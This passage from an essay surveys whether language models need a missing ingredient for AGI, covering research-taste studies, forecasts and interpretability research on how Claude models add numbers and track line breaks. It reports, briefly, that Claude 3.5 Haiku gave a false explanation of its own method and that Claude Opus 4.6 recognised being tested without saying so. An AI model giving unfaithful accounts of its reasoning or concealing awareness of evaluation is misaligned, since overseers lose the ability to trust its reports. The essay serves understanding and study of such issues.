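Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with new ideas. They had a language model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known components, modified a component or invented one. None of the submissions contained an invented component, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. When the human experts' submissions were sorted the same way, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined components, 8% modified one and none invented one. The test therefore doesn't show that invention is an ingredient the models lack and the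 experts have. Perhaps the tasks didn't call for invention, or 40 hours was too short for it.

The best human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, as it usually is in real research, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop was not statistically significant.

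TasteVal sets the problem for the model, whereas *IdeaTaste* (2026) examines what models choose to work on. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with the papers that human researchers produced. The proposals reached about 26% of the human level at matching the literature people cited, and 18% at matching their ideas. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the ones whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models were not simply finding good ideas that people had missed. The models could take up the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but they rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. Their main weakness seems to be turning a direction into a specific plan.

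### The case for a missing ingredient

Transformer reports that Yann LeCun said, before leaving Meta in 2025, that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling" large language models. This claim is about scaling alone, and RLVR is already more than scaling, so LeCun could accept every result above and still be right if reaching human-level AI takes one more addition. His stronger view, that language models are a dead end, is right only if no such addition would get them there.

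One reason to take that view seriously is that a system can predict well even with an inaccurate model of the world. Transformer describes a study in which researchers trained transformers to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The networks became almost flawless at the task, but the map implicit in their internal activity was full of impossible routes. The Othello network had learned an accurate board from a similar objective, so learning to predict only sometimes produces an accurate world model.

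No one has yet shown that LeCun's alternative can do better in general. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a model of the kind he favours, moved objects it had never encountered. But Oliver Cameron, who heads the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic environments, but an agent can act in them for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping.

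Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a different argument. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now that the scale is so large, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". METR's finding about training compute is consistent with this claim about where progress will come from. Sutskever's division into ages leaves out the possibility that language models might do much of the research.

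Bakshi doubts that any single addition would be enough. Bakshi lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one is not progress on the others. For example, a model with a better architecture might still be unable to take part in institutions as a responsible agent. Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only generally intelligent beings available to study, and so keeps only constraints that any general intelligence would have to satisfy. But with only one example, it is still hard to tell a real requirement from an accident of human history.

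### Learning after training ends

The most specific candidate for a missing ingredient is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while in use. A person who starts a job gets better at it for months. A deployed language model can use the text it is given, but its weights stay the same.

Sceptics often raise a second shortfall alongside this one, the amount of data machines need. The writer of Transformer's survey learned to drive in 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving cars, which aren't language models and do learn from experience, have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. A system that never stopped learning could still learn slowly, so fixing one shortfall would not necessarily fix the other.

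Developers can work around fixed weights by letting a model keep notes and reread them, or by retraining it every few months on records of its work. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning between moves, so over the length of a game, a record of earlier thinking replaced much of the learning it would otherwise have needed.

A job that lasts a year is harder. Notes can hold facts and explicit lessons, but a lot of skill is hard to write down, as interviews with doctors showed in the 1970s. Continual learning is only a convenience if notes and periodic retraining can capture enough of that skill; otherwise, it is an ingredient the language-model path still lacks. The evidence so far comes mostly from tasks lasting hours or days, which is too short to settle this.

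### Byrnes's argument from the cortex

The fullest argument for a different path comes from Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models don't have, and offers the human brain as proof that it exists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout. It consists of about 100 million similar units and starts life with random connections.
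2. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome. With about 3 billion letters from an alphabet of four, the genome can hold at most around 750 megabytes, and it must specify the rest of the body too.
3. Evolution had little time to change the brain between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and modern humans, and it was selecting for life on the African savannah.
4. Yet this one design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, so its ability must be general rather than a collection of inherited specialised skills.
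5. Nobody knows how the cortex works. If one of the existing theories were correct and complete, researchers could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does.

It follows that at least one powerful learning algorithm with a fairly short description remains undiscovered. This is a good argument that another path exists, but it doesn't show that the current path will fail, just as the existence of birds didn't show that aeroplanes would fail. Byrnes says as much. He believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he explicitly declines to defend that belief in the essay.

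Having a short description does not set the brain apart from language models either. In Patel's essay, a character who believes in scaling points out that a few hundred lines of Python can express the basic structure of a language model. The character also suggests that the genome is a compressed product of hundreds of millions of years of evolutionary learning. If so, comparing a child's experience with a model's training data leaves out the preparation the child inherited, although the genome's size limits how much information it can hold.

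Byrnes proposes a test for AGI in which an AI must write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. If people were like current AI, he writes, they could do parts of this work, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. No AI system has passed the test. Hardly any individual human could pass it either, though Byrnes also has groups of people in mind. An AI might fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as being unable to sign a contract or open a bank account.

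His forecasts for the new path are more radical than his test. He expects that training a human-level system from scratch will need something like one consumer gaming chip and a thousandth of the computing power used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10²². He also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first clearly impressive system on this path and superintelligence, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions. He expects that research to take at most two years.

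He expects the final stretch to be short because such a system would learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, instead of starting by imitating people. Most of the difficulty would lie in getting it to the point where anybody noticed it. Once it could reach human level by its own learning, a little more training would take it beyond that.

A commenter on the essay expects a slower transition, in which weaker and less efficient versions of the algorithm come first. Developers would run these on huge clusters of chips, probably more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. They could also make the new method useful earlier by combining it with language models or giving it human examples to imitate. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. These objections mainly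 concern the speed of the transition, and would still hold if Byrnes were right that language models lack something essential.

### Which sceptical predictions have failed?

Patel wrote his essay in December 2023 as a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Skeptic's claims are definite enough to check.

Skeptic calculated from scaling curves that an AI reliable enough to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ calculations, 5 billion times as many as went into GPT-4, and 100,000 times more text than seemed to be available. No developer has come near using that much computing power, yet by November 2026 a language model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Skeptic's calculation assumed that new abilities had to come from pretraining on more text.

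Skeptic also claimed that reinforcement learning could bring out a model's existing abilities but not add to them. This is partly right, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has nothing to reinforce unless a model sometimes succeeds. Believer replied that many rounds of training can produce abilities the original model never showed, even though each round strengthens something the model could already do. If a model solves a kind of problem once in 100 attempts, training can raise that to 10 in 100 and then 90. Developers can then set harder problems, which the improved model now solves occasionally, and train it again.

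A third claim was that language models are bad at long tasks. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 had solved 1.7% and Claude 2 4.8%. Models now complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, so the weakness was not permanent at that length. But Skeptic's standard was a month of work, and there is still no evidence on tasks that long.

Another of Skeptic's points has held up better. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, and the network must be trained on an idea many times, in different contexts, to learn it. Models can reason well about a new idea in their current text, but doing so does not change their weights.

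Byrnes's predictions have also had mixed results. In 2025 he expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines or the standard programming library PyTorch. That is hard to reconcile with METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. He also expected them never to do research autonomously, as humans do, and METR's evidence doesn't contradict that yet.

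To explain why a simple core of intelligence could exist without anyone having found it, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a large prize and lasting fame for whoever solved it. The hypothesis has since been proved, which arguably strengthens his argument, because a proof existed all along and people failed to find it for 167 years. But he also rejected the idea that language models would discover the next path by themselves. That possibility deserves more weight than he gave it, now that a language model has helped to find the proof.

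Most of the failed predictions came from mistaking a limit of pretraining, or of the models of the time, for a limit of the whole path. The predictions that still stand are about learning over months, learning from little data, and doing work that no program can check. Today's ingredients therefore seem much more likely to be enough than they did in 2023. The remaining doubts are mostly about the kind of work that Byrnes's company test requires and benchmarks seldom cover.

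### How long might a new idea take?

If the sceptics are right that AGI needs a new idea, the next question is how long that idea will take to arrive. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. He applies it to the period without a major advance.

The calculation assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point between one advance and the next. Suppose s years have passed since the last one. The next will arrive within t years only if at least a fraction s/(s + t) of the interval is already over. Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance of this is

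1 − s/(s + t) = t/(s + t)

The median wait is s. There is a one-quarter chance that the wait is s/3 or less, and a three-quarters chance that it is 3s or less. Alexander counts 9 years since the transformer and 16 since modern deep learning. He also lists chain of thought, from 2024, as a landmark, but does not use it as the starting point for an estimate. Counting from there would give s = 2.

| Last advance | s | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance within 5 years |
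|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years | 24% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 36% |
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 71% |

Alexander stresses the lower quartiles in the first two rows, which give even an advance as big as deep learning about a one-in-four chance of arriving within five years or so. The upper quartiles matter just as much. The same formula gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning.

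The third row shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as an advance. Someone who thinks chain of thought was a modest improvement would not measure the time from it, but the formula doesn't specify how big an advance has to be. The formula also gives implausible estimates just after a discovery. A month after the transformer appeared, it would have given an even chance of another equally important advance within a month. Nobody would have believed that, because people know more about research than how long it has been since the last success.

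Alexander's list allows a rough check of the formula. It has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, 9 years into that gap, the formula would have put the median date for the next advance at 1985. The actual wait was another 34 years, and the formula would have given a wait at least that long a 21% chance. This doesn't refute the formula, but it does show that the wait can run far past the median.

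Alexander thinks his estimates are, if anything, too long, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI is starting to help with the research. He also expects little delay between an invention and its full use. ChatGPT arrived five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the chips are now in place. But the formula estimates the wait for an advance of a certain size, which may not be the one AGI needs. If two ideas are missing, or the next big discovery solves a different problem, the wait will be longer.

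### Individual forecasts

Recent forecasts reflect the same disagreement, and they don't all predict the same event. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In October Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of improvement in research taste into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this result a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, and it assumes that progress on their single-chip tasks carries over to research at the leading companies.

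Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less sure that today's ingredients are enough. In a 2026 interview he gave a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. In 2025 Byrnes thought the next paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years, but stressed that nobody knows. In 2023 Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that Skeptic was right about language models and everything like them.

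## Four senses in which a system's thinking can be legible

Suppose that the way a system learns does limit how it can think. Whether people could then follow its thinking depends on what they are trying to follow:

- A system has a legible mechanism if people can follow its computation from input to output and predict how changing one step would change the result.
- It has legible concepts if people can tell what its internal categories stand for, well enough to predict which new cases fall under them.
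- It has legible reasoning if people can read what it writes while working towards an answer and learn from that text how it reached the answer.
- It has legible behaviour if people can find a pattern in what it does that lets them predict what it will do in new situations.

A system's reasoning isn't legible in this sense if its explanation, however fluent, has nothing to do with how it got its answer.

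Legibility also depends on who is reading. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes interpretability, a near-synonym, as "the interface between a model and a human". A mechanism might be legible only to a specialist with good tools and a month to study it.

### Four test cases

The four senses come apart even in familiar systems.

| System | Mechanism | Concepts | Reasoning | Behaviour |
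|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess program | Yes | Yes | Writes none | In outline |
| Human brain | Very little | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| Brain emulation | Very little at first | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| Image classifier | Partly | Partly | Writes none | On ordinary pictures |

Someone who writes a chess program by hand might give a queen nine points and a pawn one, and have the program look several moves ahead for the best score. Anyone who reads code can understand this method, but nobody could follow the whole calculation, because the program examines millions of positions before a single move. A beginner can predict that the program will win, but would have to play as well as it does to predict each of its moves.

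People understand one another with almost no knowledge of how the brain works. Nobody can trace the signals in a friend's brain, but people can usually tell what a friend means by "expensive" and whether the friend will buy a particular coat. The friend's explanations are less reliable, because people sometimes sincerely give reasons that had no influence on what they did.

The builders of a brain emulation could record every signal between its simulated neurons, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But until someone interpreted the recordings, the builders would probably learn more by talking to the emulation.

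Predictable behaviour in familiar conditions is weak evidence that a system uses human concepts. An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, is easy to predict on ordinary pictures because it mostly gives the labels a person would. But researchers found in the 2010s that changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice can make such a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Its correct labels had not shown that its category "panda" matched the human one.

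### Legible, human-like and safe

A concept can be legible even if people don't use it. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, contains a neuron (a single unit of the network) that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long took it as a sign that networks mix unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, now argues that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026). People don't normally group cat faces with car fronts, but anyone who hears the explanation can apply it to a new picture.

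Other unfamiliar concepts take more work to understand. Chess grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from puzzles, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). In the same report, Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, worries that computers will soon produce solutions no physicist can understand. He thinks other tools, perhaps themselves AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. If so, a concept's legibility will depend on the available teaching as well as on how strange the concept is.

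Legibility doesn't make a system safe either. A five-line program that deletes every file on a computer is legible, while a post office can safely use a network that reads handwritten postcodes even if nobody knows how it does this. Legibility helps people notice a danger, but they still have to look for it and be able to act on what they find.

### The learning rule and what it produces

Gradient descent can be described on one page, as the earlier example with two weights showed, but the calculation that a trained network performs is harder to describe. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare training with evolution, whose basic principles are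 simple although the organisms it produces are extremely intricate.

This explains how two people can both be right when one says that engineers know exactly how language models work and the other says that nobody does. The first is usually thinking of the learning rule, and the second of the learned mechanism.

A learning rule can itself be illegible. The genome must somehow encode the rule by which human brains learn. In AI researcher Zhangir Azerbayev's *A Dialogue on AGI* (2022), two invented characters argue over whether people could deduce this rule and rebuild it. Azerbayev calls the claim that people could do so the "legibility hypothesis".

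Gottfried thinks there is a 95% chance that people could work out something equivalent to the rule. He points out that one programmer wrote the Python interpreter, a complex program of about a megabyte, and that only a small part of the genome concerns intelligence. Edmund puts the chance at 1%. He thinks the interpreter shows how complex a program people can design, but is little evidence of whether they could decipher one that nobody designed. Evolution selected the brain's algorithm for survival, not for ease of understanding. These estimates lead Gottfried to expect that AGI will need a conceptual breakthrough, and Edmund to bet on large networks trained by gradient descent.

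Edmund supports his low figure by imagining a program drawn at random from all programs of the same complexity, which people would probably fail to understand. The comparison is doubtful because evolution modified earlier designs rather than drawing at random, and whatever it found had to fit in a genome. His point about selection is stronger and also applies to gradient descent, which scores a language model's predictions and not how easily a person could follow them.

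Even if Gottfried is right, his claim covers only the learning rule. Researchers who deduced that rule could build a system that learned as a brain does, but nobody would have chosen the connections in the resulting network. Brain-like AGI might therefore resemble today's language models, in that people would understand how it learns but not how the trained network works.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

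Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, does a sum. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method in detail. Single neurons in language models often respond to several apparently unrelated things, so the method trains a more readable network to stand in for part of the original. This network is made of "features", units that are rarely active and often correspond to something a person can name, such as "this number ends in 9". The version for Haiku had 30 million features. For any prompt, the researchers can draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer.

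When Haiku computes 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths that run side by side:

1. Some features respond to rough sizes. One for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" activates another for "the sum is near 92".
2. Other features respond to last digits. One for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates another for "the sum ends in 5".

The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer Haiku gives.

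The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is the change we would expect if the feature's label were correct, so it is good evidence that the label is accurate.

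The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method, which is the one schools teach, even when the researchers traced the sum again inside this conversation. Nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate.

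The model's thinking on this sum was legible in some of the four senses but not all. Its behaviour was as expected. Its concepts were legible, if slightly odd, since few people have a separate notion of "near 36". The mechanism was legible in outline, after a great deal of work. But the model's account of its own reasoning was wrong, and it would have convinced anyone who saw only the conversation. Haiku gave that account after answering, so the finding concerns explanations given after the fact. A model that writes out its working first may use what it has written.

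The mechanism of a much smaller network can be fully legible. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers, then verified its entire algorithm, including the rare cases that training tends to neglect. Their network learned only addition, whereas Haiku learned it along with everything else and uses the same features for sums, tables and the dates of journals.

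### How Claude knows where a line ends

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. A model that predicts such text must also predict the line breaks, but it receives only a sequence of tokens, not the page layout. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

One of their test passages is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. "Four score and seven years ago our" takes up 34, which leaves 6. The next word, "fathers", needs 8 with the space before it, so it goes on a new line. The model must therefore track how many characters are on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't yet written.

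A network's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a position in a space with many dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this activity for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. Nearby counts sit at nearby points on the curve, and its bends keep the other counts distinct. A single dimension would have been too crude to separate the counts, and a separate dimension for every count would have been wasteful.

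The model represents the line width on a similar curve. Its attention heads, the components that compare tokens, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two match best when the count is a certain amount below the width. Together, several heads tuned to different amounts give a good estimate of the space left. The model represents that estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

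To check this account, the researchers deleted the information in the six-dimensional space. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In another passage, they replaced the pattern for the true count of 42 with the patterns for other counts, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

Any typist would recognise the concept in this case, the number of characters so far, but the model stores it in a way that is nothing like a typist's tally. A researcher could easily miss this, because a simple formula fitted to the model's activity recovers the count almost perfectly (it accounts for 98.5% of the variation), as if the model kept a single running total. A researcher who knows what a system represents can therefore still have the wrong idea of how it computes.

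The mechanism can also be correctly described either as a curve or as ten features that are each active over a range of counts, much as "place cells" in a mouse's brain respond to particular places. Gurnee and colleagues began with the features and found the curve afterwards. They say that describing a model feature by feature imposes a "complexity tax", because it breaks one simple shape into many small pieces and interactions. But they could find the shape only because they already knew which quantity to look for, and knowing that will be much harder for something like irony or trust.

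Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that nobody could have discovered the curves by asking Claude about them. The essay adds that human brains may track location with similar doughnut-shaped structures, which people never notice.

### How much researchers could explain by late 2026

Researchers have several methods for looking inside a model, and some support stronger claims than others. The simplest is a probe, a small program that learns to predict some property from the model's internal activity. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, explains that a probe's success proves little because the model may not use the information the probe finds, and a powerful probe may compute the property itself.

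Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular piece of its internal activity to produce an answer. Researchers record the model's activity as it completes a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, then copy one piece of that activity into a run about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that piece helps determine the answer. Circuit tracing goes further and tries to recover the steps between the prompt and the answer.

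Circuit tracing explains only part of a model's computation, and no single figure measures how much. Ameisen and colleagues built a stand-in for an 18-layer test model and found that it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding the easiest predictions. To make the outputs match exactly on an individual prompt, they add back the stand-in's errors as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. A full graph is too large to read, and cutting the number of nodes tenfold typically reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small fraction of the mechanism.

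The circuits that people read can leave out more than this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a case in which researchers interpreted circuits built from transcoders, the kind of stand-in that circuit tracing uses. Those circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone performed as well as the whole model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Researchers judge a stand-in by whether its outputs match the original's, but two systems can give the same outputs for different reasons. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also tamper with the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts. They report that it generally does, with some deviations. The critique accepts such interventions in principle but argues that they don't scale.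 So far, the best-tested explanations, such as those of addition and line breaks, have indeed come from studying one small skill at a time.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers may not need a stand-in, because most neurons make sense as they are. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained mysterious. An earlier project, which he started at OpenAI in 2023, had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

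Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He also rebuilt InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If that holds for other networks, small architectural changes that developers made for unrelated reasons can greatly affect legibility, even when the learning rule and data stay the same.

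He presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides more independent support. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 adds "John" in response to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture if we consider only what activates it. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts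 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the conclusion of Cammarata's essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models.

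Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things, so both could be true. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can name, which is a matter of concepts. Hilton is estimating how much of the whole mechanism anyone understands. Even if every neuron were correctly labeled, someone would still have to explain how enormous numbers of them combine to produce a proof or a lie. The labels would make that easier but might leave most of it unexplained.

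### Reading concepts without the mechanism

Some newer methods identify a model's concepts without explaining its mechanism. The Jacobian lens lists words that correspond to what a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's internal activity in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. During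 an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so.

A description good enough to rebuild the activity must carry information about it. But it needn't be accurate in the ordinary sense, because the training rewards only the reconstruction, and two copies of a model could converge on wording that allows reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards faithfulness, and they checked their findings by other methods. The critique of their work adds, in its title, that identifying what a state is about doesn't explain how the model arrived at it or what it will do next.

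Automatic labels can fail even at identification. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break study on openly available models and found similar features for position in the line. The software-generated labels for those features often missed their role in counting.

The largest research teams have meanwhile adopted more modest goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems it could solve and measure. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, made partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Neither team says that a full account of a model is impossible, but people who expect AGI to have a legible mechanism can no longer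 assume that these teams are mainly working towards such an account.

Another option is to make legibility a goal of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* modifies each stage, from the choice of data to the training objective, so that people can trace an output to the words in the prompt that affected it, the concepts that contributed to it, and similar examples in the training data. Tracing an output this way still reveals much less than a legible mechanism would. But two language models could learn by the same rule, from much the same text, and differ in how much of their thinking people can follow.

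## The argument that the source of a skill decides how the system thinks

Gradient descent can produce a familiar mechanism or a very strange one, so premise B needs a more specific link between how a system learns and how it thinks. The best-developed candidate is the source of the system's skills. The argument goes like this:

1. Every skill comes from a programmer, from imitation of agents who already have it, or from search by consequences, which means trying or simulating options and keeping those that work.
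2. Skills that come from programmers or from imitation pass through human thinking, while skills that come from search need not.
3. Skills far beyond human level can only come from search.
4. AGI will have skills far beyond human level, so its thinking will not be human-shaped.

Steven Byrnes has written the fullest defence of these premises, although he mainly uses them to predict motives. He expects an AI that gets its skills from search to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. If none of those skills come from human thinking, people also have less reason to expect the AI to think in familiar ways.

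### Where skills come from

The list of sources comes from *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, by the pseudonymous forum writer tailcalled (2023). The same subtasks keep coming up in the world, and an AI has to get solutions to them through some process. In ordinary programming, a person notices a subtask and designs a solution, but there are far too many subtasks for programmers to cover. Imitation is a shortcut. People write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and they usually follow "2 + 2" with the right answer, so a system that learns to produce similar text picks up both the fact and the arithmetic. Search needs no skilled teacher, but it needs a way to find out what an action leads to, either by taking the action or by consulting a model of the world.

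Search, in tailcalled's broad sense, includes evolution, markets, reinforcement learning and even gradient descent, which looks for weights that reduce an error. Pretraining is then also a search, so the distinction between imitation and search no longer holds. The two can still be distinguished by what training treats as evidence that a piece of behaviour works. Pretraining relies on the fact that somebody wrote it, while RLVR relies on the answer having passed a check.

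Training on human feedback is reinforcement learning, but usually nobody carries out the model's suggestions to see what happens. If a model recommends mixing two cleaning products, a rater marks the answer down because they expect it to cause harm. tailcalled compares this to programming, since a person uses their own understanding to decide what a computer should do. Skills and habits that come from reinforcement learning may therefore have been shaped by human thinking, depending on who or what gives the reward.

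A reader pointed out a gap in the list in the comments, which is that a network trained to predict protein sequences gains a real skill without imitating any skilled agent. The reply was that the skill comes from evolution, which made the proteins and is a form of search. That supports the claim that every skill has one of three sources, but it weakens the next premise, because evolution has no thoughts for the network to pick up. A network can pick up human thinking through imitation only if people's thinking produced the data.

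Weather is an even harder case, because nothing designed or selected the clouds. tailcalled describes predicting it as building a map, which other parts of a system can then use to choose actions. But forecasting rain is itself a skill, so it would be simpler to add a fourth source, learning the regularities of the world directly. Language models also learn this way, because their training text includes tables of measurements and experimental results, which depend on the world as well as on how scientists think.

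### How an observation becomes an output

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, which no brain does. When a training text continues with "a", gradient descent makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context. A person who hears somebody speak learns to expect certain sounds, but to say the same thing, their brain must send commands to the larynx, and there is no straightforward way to translate the expected sounds into those commands.

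Byrnes gives the example of seeing Ahmed stand in a queue for a few minutes and get an ice cream, with nobody minding. The observer learns that this works, but will join the queue only if they already want an ice cream. People do imitate one another, but according to Byrnes they do it because they want to, and that desire ultimately comes from the brain's rewards. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A language model that has only been pretrained continues either person's text without any such preference.

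A brain-like AGI would therefore treat what people do as information about the world. It could learn a great deal from watching them, but its rewards would determine what it did with the knowledge. Byrnes would say that today's language models produce a particular step of a skilful plan because a human would have produced it in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AGI would produce it as part of a plan that its past and present rewards have led it to want to carry out.

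One reader doubted that people learn only in this way. Children seem to absorb much from their culture without being rewarded for it, including the knowledge that hidden objects still exist and the assumptions about cause and agency built into the grammar of their language. Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks in one study behaved as if they knew about hidden objects, though they had never met another animal. His reply addresses the first example but not the second. If people take in some habits of thought directly, the difference between a brain and a language model is a matter of degree.

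### One proof, counted in bits

Today's language models learn from both imitation and search. Byrnes puts the share of imitation at 99% and supports the figure with an example he calls "somewhat-made-up". In the example, a prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof, and each stage of training raises the chance that the model produces a correct one.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Increase | Bits |
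|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
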